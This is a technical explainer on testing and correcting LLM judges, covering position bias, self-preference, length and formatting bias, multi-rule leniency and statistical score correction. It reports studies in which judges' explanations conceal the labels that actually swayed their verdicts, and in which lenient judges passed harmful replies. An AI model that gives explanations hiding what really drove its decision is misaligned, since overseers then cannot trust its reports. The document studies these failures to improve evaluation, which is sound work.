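To correct for position bias, a developer can have the judge grade each pair of answers in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins twice. Any other result is a tie. This doubles the number of judgments. For large comparisons, the developer can instead randomise the order, which stops position from favouring either model on average but leaves individual verdicts as unreliable as before. Zheng and colleagues also tried adding worked examples to the judge's instructions. This raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5%, but they did not adopt it,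 partly because a more consistent judge is not necessarily more accurate.

### Running the same judgement again

Norman and colleagues tested repeatability by running each judgement three to five times with the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices, set to zero. On a scale where 1 means identical verdicts every time, judges averaged 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash, like Qwen 3 8B, combined high repeatability (0.988) with strong position bias (0.125, compared with 0.192 for Qwen).

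Many systems leave the temperature at its default, where verdicts vary more. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two small OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judge 29 pairs of answers 50 times each at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. Two single runs would disagree with each other more often than that, since either one could differ from the most common verdict.

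Consistency varied widely between pairs. Each judge gave the same verdict every time on about a third of the pairs, but on 28% of pairs more than a fifth of its verdicts differed from its majority verdict. On one reasoning question, GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict appeared in only 44% of runs. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning altered the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the inconsistency but did not remove it.

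These figures are close to a worst case. Yagubyan chose pairs in which both answers were good, and when the judges scored the answers separately, the average gap was under 0.4 points out of 10. Much of the flipping therefore came from making the judges choose between answers they rated almost equally. The order of the answers also varied at random between runs, so some of what looks like randomness may be position bias. The test used 29 pairs and two judges from one company, so the exact percentages will not carry over to other settings.

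Repeating the judgement and taking a majority vote reduces random error. In this test, the majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time, and 15 runs on the least stable pairs. But the 50-run verdict is only the answer the judge gives most often, which can still be wrong.

Large swings can also come from the scoring rubric rather than the judge. According to Lagonsin, Google's guidance treats them as a sign that the rubric is too ambiguous, which costs less to fix than running everything 11 times.

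### A five-step protocol

Norman and colleagues turned their findings into a minimum protocol for anyone about to deploy a judge:

1. Report Cohen's kappa, or a similar chance-corrected measure, beside any raw agreement figure, and treat it as the main result.
2. Show every pair in both orders and report how far the share of first-place wins is from one half.
3. Repeat each judgement at least three times at a temperature of zero, with caching turned off so that the system doesn't simply return a stored reply.
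4. Test the judge on at least two benchmarks, one labelled for preference and one for correctness.
5. If repeatability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The protocol requires few resources and catches the reported failures, but it needs some changes. The limit of 0.10 in the last step is loose. If a judge picks whichever answer comes first on 20% of pairs and ignores position on the rest, the first answer wins 60% of the time instead of 50%. That judge would be right at the limit even though order decided a fifth of its verdicts.

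The study's figures don't quite fit this arithmetic. Qwen 3 8B changed its verdict on 19% of pairs, which should produce a position bias of no more than about 0.095, half the reported 0.192. Ties or an unexplained difference in scale may have inflated the reported figure. The conclusion about Qwen still holds, because it changed more of its MT-Bench verdicts than any other judge. But a developer would do better to set a limit on the share of changed verdicts.

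If the judge will grade a particular product's outputs, the developer should also replace the public benchmarks in step four with a gold set of those outputs, because the study found that results transfer poorly.

### Replacing the judge

A test result applies only to the judge and instructions that were tested. Companies retire old models and release new ones every few months, and Norman and colleagues warn that providers sometimes change a model without announcing it. A change of judge can change the scores even when the outputs stay the same. If a better judge passed 95% of correct answers and failed 85% of incorrect ones, the score of the model in the hundred-answer example would drop from 66% to 63%. Someone tracking the score would think the model had got slightly worse.

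A newer or larger judge is not always better. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) used four sets of human-labelled judgements to test four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. They made 18 comparisons, each between a judge and the next size or release on the same items. After they allowed for the number of comparisons, only two showed a clear improvement. Both were between the smallest Qwen model and the second smallest. On LLMBar, a benchmark of deliberately misleading pairs, that step raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. None of the MiniMax upgrades made a detectable difference.

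On PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons, the largest Qwen model was no more accurate than the smallest (77% against 78%). The top-scoring judge on each of the three sets of paired answers came from a different company. The newest MiniMax release, M2.7, changed 14.7% of its LLMBar verdicts when the answers swapped places, the highest rate among the four releases.

These tests could have missed a small real improvement, and two model families are too few to show how upgrades usually turn out. But the tests show that a developer can't assume an upgrade will leave the measurements unchanged or improve them. The safe procedure is to keep the old outputs, have both judges grade them and the gold set, and publish both series of scores side by side for a while. If the old judge is no longer available, earlier and later scores are not comparable unless someone regrades the old outputs.

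The software that turns the judge's text into a verdict needs the same care. Yang and colleagues also had pairs of judges debate their verdicts and saw large gains. But their program had counted any unreadable initial verdict as a vote for the first answer, without recording how often this happened, so they could not say how much of the gain came from the debate. A new judge that formats its replies differently can cause the same problem, so developers should log every unreadable reply and how the program treated it.

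### When people disagree

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built SAGE, a test that uses no human labels, in response to the objection that people are inconsistent too and their labels are therefore a poor standard. SAGE checks whether a judge keeps its preference between two answers, and whether its preferences are transitive, meaning that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. These checks are a useful first screen because a judge that fails them is unreliable. But a judge that always chose the longest answer would pass, so labels or some other source of truth are still needed to show that a judge prefers the right answers.

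It is fairer to measure how much human raters disagree and compare the judge against that. Yang and colleagues compared each human rater with the others, then did the same for the judges. On PandaLM, people reached a kappa of 0.92 and the best judge 0.75, so the judge clearly had room to improve. On a set of technical-support answers, people reached 0.56 and the best judge 0.62. The technical-support labels are too noisy to show whether any further improvement in the judge is real, and the judge's higher score doesn't mean it is better than a person at the task.

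The study by Raina and colleagues shows how hard such results can be to interpret. They asked GPT-5.4 to assess 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three judge models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) then rated from 1 to 5 how thoroughly it had handled each step of the legal test. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa that works for several raters and graded scales), was 0.41 among the judges and only 0.09 among the students. Yet each judge's ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

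Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges share a pattern of their own instead of tracking human judgement, and that they can't replace human raters. The first conclusion may be true, but the data can't establish it. The students' ratings were bunched near the top of the scale and usually within a point of each other, but the students agreed little on which answers deserved the higher marks. An average of three such ratings is mostly noise. By the Spearman–Brown formula, which estimates how reliable an average of several ratings is, even a perfect judge of quality would correlate with that average at only about 0.48, so GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 is respectable.

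Agreement among the judges doesn't prove they are accurate either, because models can share the same mistakes. The study does support using these judges for broad comparisons. GPT-5.4 worked from three different sets of instructions, and the students and all three judges ranked these in the same order. But neither the judges' nor the students' grades are very reliable for a single legal assessment.

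Some disagreement between a judge and human raters comes from ambiguity rather than error. A comment may be toxic on one reasonable reading and harmless on another, and the instructions may not say which reading to use. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when raters must still pick one answer. Suppose 30 comments out of 100 could go either way, and both the people and the judge recognise this. If the people label the doubtful comments toxic and the judge labels them harmless, they will agree on at most 70 comments, even though they interpret all 100 the same way. Another judge that misreads the comments but also labels the doubtful ones toxic could agree with the people more often.

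A forced choice, in which the rater must pick one answer, doesn't record whether the rater was in doubt, so collecting more labels of this kind doesn't help. Guerdan and colleagues instead asked raters to mark every answer they considered reasonable. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges selected using forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than those selected using the fuller labels. In an earlier version of the study, Mistral Small ranked seventh of eight models at rating toxicity when tested against forced-choice labels, but first when tested against the fuller labels.

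A developer can get most of this benefit by adding a "could be either" option to the labelling form and telling labellers to use it whenever both answers are defensible. The two labellers should then discuss their remaining disagreements. Some will be slips, which they can correct, and others will reveal a gap in the rubric. Whoever uses the scores should decide any cases that are still unresolved. A moderator on a children's website might treat every doubtful comment as toxic, while a newspaper might allow them all, so the same judge could suit one and not the other.

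## Checking what sways a judge besides quality

A gold set shows how often a judge is wrong, but not why. The cause matters because some errors favour one of the models being compared. For example, a judge that scores long answers too highly can rank a wordy model above a better but terser one, even if the judge agrees well with people overall.

### Changing one feature at a time

The basic test is to take outputs the judge has already graded, change one feature that shouldn't affect the grade while keeping the content the same, and run the judge again. The share of verdicts that change shows how much that feature matters. The simplest version swaps the order of two answers to detect position bias.

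Judges also change some verdicts when nothing has changed, so the developer should rerun the unedited outputs too and count only the changes beyond that baseline. The direction of the changes helps distinguish bias from instability. If adding headings turns twenty losses into wins and no wins into losses, the judge favours headings. Ten changes in each direction would mean the judge is unstable.

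Another version uses pairs of answers with the same content, only one of which has the feature, so the right verdict is always a tie. The judge's lean is the share of verdicts for the answer with the feature minus the share for the answer without it. A lean of 0 means no preference overall, and 1 means the judge chose the answer with the feature every time.

### Length and formatting

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, built such pairs from 50 questions and gave them to five judges released by mid-2025. For the length pairs, a model padded short answers with elaboration but no new facts, raising their average length from 64 words to 178. In the formatting pairs, one version used markdown (symbols that produce headings, bullet points and bold type) and the other was plain prose.

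| Judge | Lean towards the longer answer | Lean towards markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Three of the judges rewarded padding, while Claude slightly preferred the shorter answer. A length correction that suits one judge could therefore make another worse. Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, and every judge chose the complete version at least 88% of the time, so the judges could detect missing content.

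The judges' preference for markdown was larger, but it is less clearly a fault, since headings and lists can make an answer easier to read. Soumik and a volunteer each read 30 of the pairs and chose the markdown version 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two readers is a very small sample, and they agreed on only about half the pairs, which suggests that the formatting made little difference to them.

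Claude chose markdown every time for mathematics and factual questions, but favoured neither format for creative writing. Unless users will see and care about the formatting, the developer should convert both answers to plain text before the judge reads them.

### Labels and instructions

A judge can also react to what it is told about an answer. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), researchers had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compare pairs of answers with made-up labels, then swapped the labels. Both judges favoured whichever answer was dated 2025 over the one dated 1950. They also preferred answers labelled as human, followed by those labelled as AI and then those labelled as being of unknown origin.

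Labels can affect a judge even when they don't name a model. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models score sets of story ideas from 1 to 7. Sets labelled "your own selection" averaged 4.9, compared with 4.5 for sets labelled "another language model". All ten judges showed a gap, and it was the same whether the label was true or false. So hiding model names is not enough if the prompt still asks the judge to check "your answer".

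Other parts of the instructions can also sway a judge. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave judges pairs of programs or tests, one good and one bad, and added one cue at a time to the prompt. A distracting cue reduced a GPT-based judge's accuracy at judging software tests from 77% to 63%. Several other cues, such as a remark that one option was a refined version, raised accuracy when they pointed to the right answer and lowered it when they pointed to the wrong one. These effects can cancel out when accuracy is averaged.

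### Does a judge favour its own writing?

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to score its own or a related model's outputs higher than their quality warrants. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng brought it to wide attention in 2024 with a study of news summaries. They found that models could recognise their own summaries, and that models that were better at recognising them also tended to prefer them more strongly.

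A judge may favour its own writing because that writing is familiar. A language model assigns a probability to every text, and it usually assigns its own writing some of the highest. If it also rates probable text as more fluent and correct, it will give its own writing high marks without identifying it as its own. A simpler explanation is that the judge's answers really are better. A strong model that gives better answers than a weak one on every question should choose its own every time.

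Researchers can use trusted labels to tell whether a judge prefers its own answers because they are better or because it is biased. The labels, which come from an answer key, tests or independent graders, show which answer in each pair is better. Voting for its own answer is correct when that answer is better, so only votes for its own answer when it is worse can be evidence of bias.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that even this comparison exaggerates the bias. If a judge has answered a question badly, the question is probably hard for it, so it may fail to recognise any bad answer to that question. They therefore compare the judge's support for its own bad answer with its support for another model's bad answer to the same question, and count only the extra support for its own as self-preference.

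They applied this control to four earlier studies, including the one on news summaries. On average, it accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods had measured, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. But this average hides a pattern in one set of results, for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on everyday requests:

| Size of judge (parameters) | Support for its own worse answer | Excess over support for another model's worse answer |
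|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest judges were close to guessing, so they supported bad answers whoever had written them. The largest judge supported bad answers much less often, but it supported its own more than twice as often as another model's. This helps explain why studies disagree about how self-preference changes with model size. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which supplied the data for this test, concluded that larger models show less of it. Larger models do make fewer mistakes in their own favour, but for the models tested here, a larger share of those mistakes is specific to their own writing. The labels came from a vote of three other models, and all the judges are now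 old, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

### Twenty judges, in both directions

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to measure self-preference without human labels. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of 10. The researchers treated answers within a quarter of a point of each other as equally good. To check this rule, three experts sorted 1,000 answers by quality. Their groupings agreed with it for about 80% of pairs, most of which were deliberately chosen to be close in quality.

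Each of the twenty models then judged its own answers against equally good ones, with each pair shown in both orders. The researchers counted how often each model chose its own answer both times. They then subtracted a baseline, which was how often the model chose a particular answer both times when two other models had written the pair.

Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%, a self-preference of 0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%, a self-preference of -0.23. Of the 20 models, eight favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to neutral. A model's ability to tell good answers from bad didn't predict which group it fell into.

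Subtracting the baseline can't remove a judge's general tastes, such as a preference for long answers, though Yang, Hu and colleagues say it does. Their baseline counts each answer in an outside pair in turn, so it equals half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders, whichever answer it prefers. A judge that likes long answers and writes long answers would still appear to favour itself.

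A judge swayed by something besides quality makes comparisons between models unfair, whatever the cause. But the cause affects the remedy, because hiding the author's name doesn't remove a preference for a particular style.

To keep writing style from affecting the scores, Chae and colleagues had each model choose 20 story ideas from the same list of 200, so every set drew on the same ready-made sentences. Seven of the ten judges gave their own sets higher average scores than other models' sets, without knowing who had chosen them. However, the other judges tended to like those sets too. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's choices and each judge's generosity, the difference was almost zero (0.003 points out of 7).

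That result excludes two judges that barely distinguished between the sets. On every criterion, at least 81% of their scores fell on two neighbouring numbers. With them included, a simpler analysis found a lean of 0.18 points, but an analysis that let the effect vary between judges again found nothing significant. The result fits the idea that self-preference comes largely from familiar wording, though choosing story ideas is very different from most of what judges grade.

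The safest judge comes from a different company than any of the models being compared. If that isn't possible, the developer should find pairs in the gold set where the judge's own model gave the worse answer, and check whether the judge makes mistakes more often on them than on pairs where another model gave an equally poor answer.

### Judges related to the training data

A judge from another company may still be biased, because developers often train models on text that another model wrote. Suppose a company trains its model on answers from GPT and then uses GPT to compare that model with a rival. The trained model's answers will resemble GPT's in some ways, and GPT may score them higher for that resemblance, a bias researchers call *preference leakage*.

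*Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that judges clearly favoured models trained on the judges' own output. The effect was stronger for smaller trained models and hard to detect, especially on subjective questions. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) explains that this bias can arise when the judge generated the other model's training data, when one model was derived from the other, or when both belong to the same family.

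A developer can record which models wrote its own model's training data, and keep those models and related ones from judging it. This is harder with other companies' models, because most labs don't disclose where their training data came from. In that case, the main protection is a human-labelled sample.

### When a judge prefers AI writing to human writing

A judge can also favour AI-written text in general. For *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 105 people with experience of writing AI research papers. These experts compared literature reviews written by people and by nine AI systems, without knowing which were which. The researchers turned about 3,000 of these comparisons into ratings like those of chess players. A model judge, Qwen3-235B, also judged 500 of the pairs.

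| Author of the draft | Experts' rating | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1669 | 310 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1449 | 2490 |
| Sonar Deep Research | 1286 | 2096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1136 | 1068 |
| Qwen3-235B (the judge itself) | 836 | 923 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 400 | 165 |

On the Elo scale used in chess, the experts' ratings mean that GPT-5.2 would beat a human draft about 22% of the time, while the judge's ratings mean that it would almost never lose.

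Self-preference doesn't explain this, because the judge ranked its own drafts well below GPT-5.2's. It put the nine AI systems in the same order as the experts did, except that two pairs of neighbours swapped places, with a Qwen system moving up in each. Its large error was ranking the human drafts eighth, when the experts had ranked them first. A developer who tested this judge only on AI-written drafts would have missed that error.

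Zhao, Chen and colleagues attribute the result to a preference for polished, model-like prose. That is plausible, but they didn't edit the drafts to test it, so the cause could be length, formatting or something else. Their choice of judge may also have made the result unusually bad. Without any help, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced rankings much closer to the experts' (correlations of 0.77 and 0.81, compared with 0.47 for Qwen).

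Showing the judge earlier expert verdicts on similar drafts raised Qwen's correlation to 0.79 and the other two to above 0.95. The same number of randomly chosen examples raised Qwen's to only 0.63. Anyone comparing people with AI should therefore include human work in the gold set and, if possible, show the judge relevant expert verdicts.

### One rule or fifty-seven

A judge can interpret the same rule differently when it is given other rules alongside it. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation in which a parent asked an AI whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old. The AI replied that melatonin was generally considered safe and said that, if it were deciding, it would probably try melatonin for a few weeks.

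Claude Haiku 5.5 judged a reply against a single rule against regulated advice, such as medical advice, and found a violation. When the same rule appeared in a list of 57 rules, the judge wrote "I don't see major violations" and passed the reply.

Liao and colleagues tested six judges on 500 conversations, using a simplified version of the rules that OpenAI publishes for its models. They compared each judge's verdict on a whole list of rules with the verdict implied by its separate judgments on each rule. The two conflicted in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations when the list had two rules, and in 40% to 80% when it had all 57. The judges were almost always more lenient when they saw the full list, including on a rule against pursuing goals that nobody had given the AI.

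When the judges had to give a verdict on every rule in the list before the overall one, the overall verdict almost always followed from the others. The list had changed how they read the individual rules, so the problem wasn't just in how they combined their verdicts.

These figures measure inconsistency rather than error, and the separate verdicts aren't necessarily right. If one false alarm is enough to fail a reply, a judge with a 2% false alarm rate per rule would wrongly fail about 68% of replies that break no rules, over 57 independent checks. Some of the largest shifts were on rules such as "Be creative", where a judge checking that rule alone may be too strict. The leniency is more worrying in cases like one on Liao and colleagues' website, where a judge given the full list passed a reply telling a suicidal user that their family would be better off without them.

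The remedies had mixed results:

- Making the judge go through every rule reduced the inconsistency for three judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna, but increased it for two, including Claude Haiku 5.5.
- Training one judge, Gemma 4 31B, to match its own separate verdicts cut its inconsistency from 71% to 38%. This mainly changed its verdicts on the full list, as intended.
- Rewriting the rules to state priorities and exceptions fixed 18% to 21% of conversations and created new conflicts in 4%.

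Most developers can't retrain a commercial judge, but they can rewrite the rules they give it. They can also have it check the few most important rules one at a time and the style rules together. A gold set should include examples that break each important rule, so that the developer can see which way of prompting the judge catches more violations.

### Do the judge's reasons reveal the influence?

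A judge's explanations can't be relied on to reveal these influences. In the tests with false dates and authors, *The Silent Judge* found that the explanations never mentioned the labels, even when changing the labels had changed the verdict. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) extends the test to the supposed author's education, age, gender and ethnicity. Open-weight models occasionally mentioned the cue. Commercial models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families mentioned cues less often but weren't less biased.

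Reading a judge's explanations therefore can't replace changing the feature and running the judge again. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Abhishek Kumar (2026) proposes doing this with labels. The judge sees the same texts with no labels, true labels, swapped labels or meaningless labels, and the researcher compares the verdicts and explanations. If the judge praises a text for different qualities when only the label has changed, it is probably justifying a verdict that the label influenced. Kumar also suggests making the judge set out its evidence before it states a preference.

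A judge's explanations can still suggest what to test. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) had judges explain their own mistakes at length, and a second model searched the explanations for possible biases, such as a bias towards anything new or unusual. The second model then rewrote the worse answer in each pair to appeal to the suspected bias, and the researchers measured whether the judge made more mistakes. Across seven small judges, the rewrites that passed this test raised the error rate by an average of 6.9 percentage points.

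That average is probably too high, because the researchers accepted any suspected bias that raised the error rate at all. Some would have raised it by chance, and those that lowered it weren't counted. The method is useful for finding possible biases, which the developer should then test again on fresh examples.

### Which remedies work

Soumik also compared ways to make the five judges less biased: judging in both orders and counting conflicting verdicts as a tie, reasoning step by step before deciding, and combining both with a scoring rubric. The table shows how many percentage points each method changed agreement with the labels by, on 400 pairs from MT-Bench and 200 misleading pairs from LLMBar.

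| Judge | Both orders: MT-Bench | Both orders: LLMBar | Reasoning: MT-Bench | Reasoning: LLMBar | Combined: MT-Bench | Combined: LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.7 | −7.5 | +0.2 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −7.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.7 | −1.5 | +2.0 | +3.0 | +7.5 | +1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.8 | −4.0 | +7.3 | +13.0 | +11.5 | +4.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.0 | −6.5 | +1.0 | +4.0 | +4.5 | −13.0 |
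| GPT-4o | +1.5 | −11.1 | +0.4 | +3.0 | +0.7 | −8.1 |

On MT-Bench, differences under about 4 points could easily be due to chance. The combined method's gains for Claude and Gemini Flash are the most secure because they remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Claude's gain from reasoning remains significant after this correction in only one of Soumik's two analyses. A rubric alone made little difference on MT-Bench and lowered Llama's score on LLMBar by 8 points.

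Judging in both orders helped on MT-Bench and hurt on LLMBar, largely because of ties. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, while every judge except Claude did so only about 4% of the time, so calling a tie when the two verdicts conflict often matches the human label. LLMBar has a right answer for every pair, so every tie counts as a mistake. When one answer must be correct, a developer should still judge in both orders, but send pairs with conflicting verdicts to a person or a stronger check.

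Better agreement doesn't mean less bias, either. The combined method produced the best score on MT-Bench, 71% for Gemini Flash, but it made four of the five judges lean further towards longer answers, with GPT-4o going from −0.04 to +0.28. It barely changed Gemini Pro's lean towards markdown and slightly increased Claude's. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the lean towards markdown more, from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini Pro. But the only length preference it reduced was Claude's, which went from slightly favouring short answers to slightly favouring long ones.

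To reduce judges' preference for their own answers, Yang, Hu and colleagues had them choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the answer that won on most of these criteria. This cut self-preference by an average of 31.5% in the four strongly biased models they tried, but the drop was 70% for LongCat and averaged less than 20% for the other three. Asking judges to reason before choosing sometimes made self-preference slightly worse.

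None of these prompts is reliable enough to use without testing it on the specific judge. Where possible, it is better to remove the feature itself by stripping out formatting and hiding names and dates. Length is harder to remove without changing the content, but the developer can report results separately for pairs of answers of similar length. If a model's lead disappears in those pairs, it may be due to the judge's bias toward longer answers.

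## Correcting a score for the judge's mistakes

A developer who knows how often a judge passes right answers and fails wrong ones can use a simple calculation to estimate the share of right answers from the judge's pass rate. If the judge is weak, this estimate can be less precise than one based on the human labels alone.

### Judges that passed almost everything

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured how lenient AI judges can be. The team, mostly from the National University of Singapore, had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Each model then judged all 14 sets of feedback, marking every comment valid or invalid. Human experts had labelled the comments from six of the models, and labelling five of those six sets took about 200 hours.

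Most judges passed over 96% of the valid comments but failed under 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 53.5% of the invalid comments, but it passed only 83.8% of the valid ones, the lowest share of any judge. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges. Passing invalid comments did little to lower raw agreement, because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid.

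These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the study covers one task. Judges can also be too strict, as Jin and Chen found for code and Rao and Callison-Burch found for graded scales, so developers have no standard amount to subtract from a judge's score.

Jain and colleagues first tried voting. The worst single judge missed a model's true score by 17.6 points, and a majority vote of all 14 judges cut the worst error only to 14.8. Much of the remaining error arose because 9.7% of verdicts were missing or unreadable, and the voting rule in effect counted these as votes against the comment. After the researchers repaired most of them, the worst error fell to 4.8 points.

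A "minority veto", which marks a comment invalid if at least four judges reject it, did better, with a worst error of 2.8 points. That figure is probably too low, because the researchers chose the threshold of four using the same labels they tested it on. The veto still passed 69% of the invalid comments. Its scores were close to the true ones because it also rejected 4.5% of the valid comments, and these models produce so many more valid comments than invalid ones that the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel.

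### How a lenient judge hides differences

Take a judge with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25, roughly what the Singapore team found. It passes 96% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones. The pass rates for two models follow from the formula in the first section:

- Model that is right 60% of the time: 0.96 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 87.6%
- Model that is right 80% of the time: 0.96 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 91.8%

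Replacing a wrong answer with a right one raises the chance that the judge passes it by only 21 percentage points. Every measured difference is therefore 21% of the true one, so a true difference of 20 points shows up as 4.2 points.

This judge can still look accurate, because its false passes and false fails cancel out when 94.9% of a model's answers are right. In the Singapore study, 95.4% of Claude Opus 3's comments and 86.5% of GPT-4's were valid. This judge would score them at 95.0% and 93.2%. A developer who checked the judge only on Claude Opus 3 would find almost no error in the score and, if they then used it to screen weaker models, would conclude that those models were nearly as good.

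### Working back to the true rate

To undo the distortion, start from the same formula, with t for the true share of right answers:

pass rate = sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t)

Collecting the terms that contain t gives:

pass rate = (1 − specificity) + t × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Solving for t gives the correction:

true rate = (pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

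For the model that scored 87.6%, this is (0.876 + 0.25 − 1) ÷ (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.126 ÷ 0.21 = 0.60, which recovers the true 60%.

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues apply it to model judges. The divisor, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often. When J is 0, the formula divides by zero and the score cannot be corrected.

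An impossible corrected score is a useful warning. This judge's pass rate should be between 75% (if every answer is wrong) and 96% (if every answer is right). A pass rate of 70% would give a "true rate" of −24%. This can happen by chance in a small sample, but otherwise it means that the error rates were measured on a different kind of output than the judge is now grading.

The gold set doesn't need the same share of right answers as the outputs under test, because sensitivity depends only on the right answers and specificity only on the wrong ones. A developer can therefore add wrong answers to the gold set, as long as they resemble those the model under test produces.

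### What dividing by 0.21 costs

If the judge grades 1,000 answers, random error gives the 87.6% a margin of about 2 points either side. Dividing by 0.21 multiplies that margin by 4.8, so the corrected score is 60%, plus or minus 9.7 points. People could match that precision by labelling about 100 answers.

This assumes that the developer knows the judge's error rates exactly. In practice they come from a gold set, which adds its own random error. Lee and colleagues combine all the sources in one formula:

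variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + t² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] ÷ J²

Here p is the pass rate, n is the number of answers the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and right answers in the gold set. With 80 wrong answers and 120 right ones, the three terms in the brackets are about 0.00011, 0.00038 and 0.00012. The largest comes from the specificity, which was estimated from only 80 answers. The margin grows to 23 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 83%.

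If those 200 labelled answers are a random sample, the developer could report that 60% of them were right, with a margin of 6.8 points. The correction gives a much wider margin because it doesn't use that 60% figure. Having the judge grade more answers hardly helps, since even an unlimited number would leave a margin of about 21 points. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind, then using the rest to measure whichever error rate contributes more uncertainty.

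They also work out when a corrected judge gives a better estimate than the same number of human labels alone. A judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both, and that is enough only if the model being graded is right about half the time. At 90% on both, the judge helps if the model is right between 17% and 83% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

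The correction removed bias on Chatbot Arena. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the human votes as the gold set, it brought the estimated win rates of all six models closer to the win rates from human votes. The 95% intervals contained the human win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

### One correction for every model

Labelling a gold set for each model is expensive, so one option is to measure the judge once and apply the same correction to every model. The last remedy that Jain and colleagues propose relies on this. They assume that each judge has one sensitivity and one specificity, whichever model it grades, and write the pass-rate formula for every pairing of model and judge. This gives 196 observed pass rates from which to estimate 42 unknowns. A regression finds the values that fit best, constrained by the human labels.

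Without labels, the regression's worst error averaged 15.8 points. With labels for one model, the regression matched the best voting method, and with labels for five models, the error was 1.2 points.

The regression's 1.2-point error is less impressive than it looks. Each test fitted the regression to five of the six labelled models and predicted the sixth, so 1.2 is the average of six single errors, while the veto's 2.8 is the worst of six. Five of the six models also had true scores between 92.8% and 95.4%. Guessing that each model matched the average of the other five would have missed by 2.3 points on average. The regression beats that guess, but models this similar are an easy test of whether one set of error rates works for every model.

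The assumption can fail badly. For example, a judge might pass 96% of right answers from both model A and model B, but catch 25% of A's wrong answers and 60% of B's.

| | True rate | Pass rate | Corrected with A's error rates | Corrected with its own error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 89.7% | 70% | 70% |
| Model B | 75% | 82.0% | 33% | 75% |

Model B is 5 points better than model A, but the judge's raw scores put A ahead by 7.7 points. Correcting both scores with the judge's error rates on A's outputs widens that false lead to 37 points. The order comes out right only when each model's score is corrected with the error rates measured on its own outputs.

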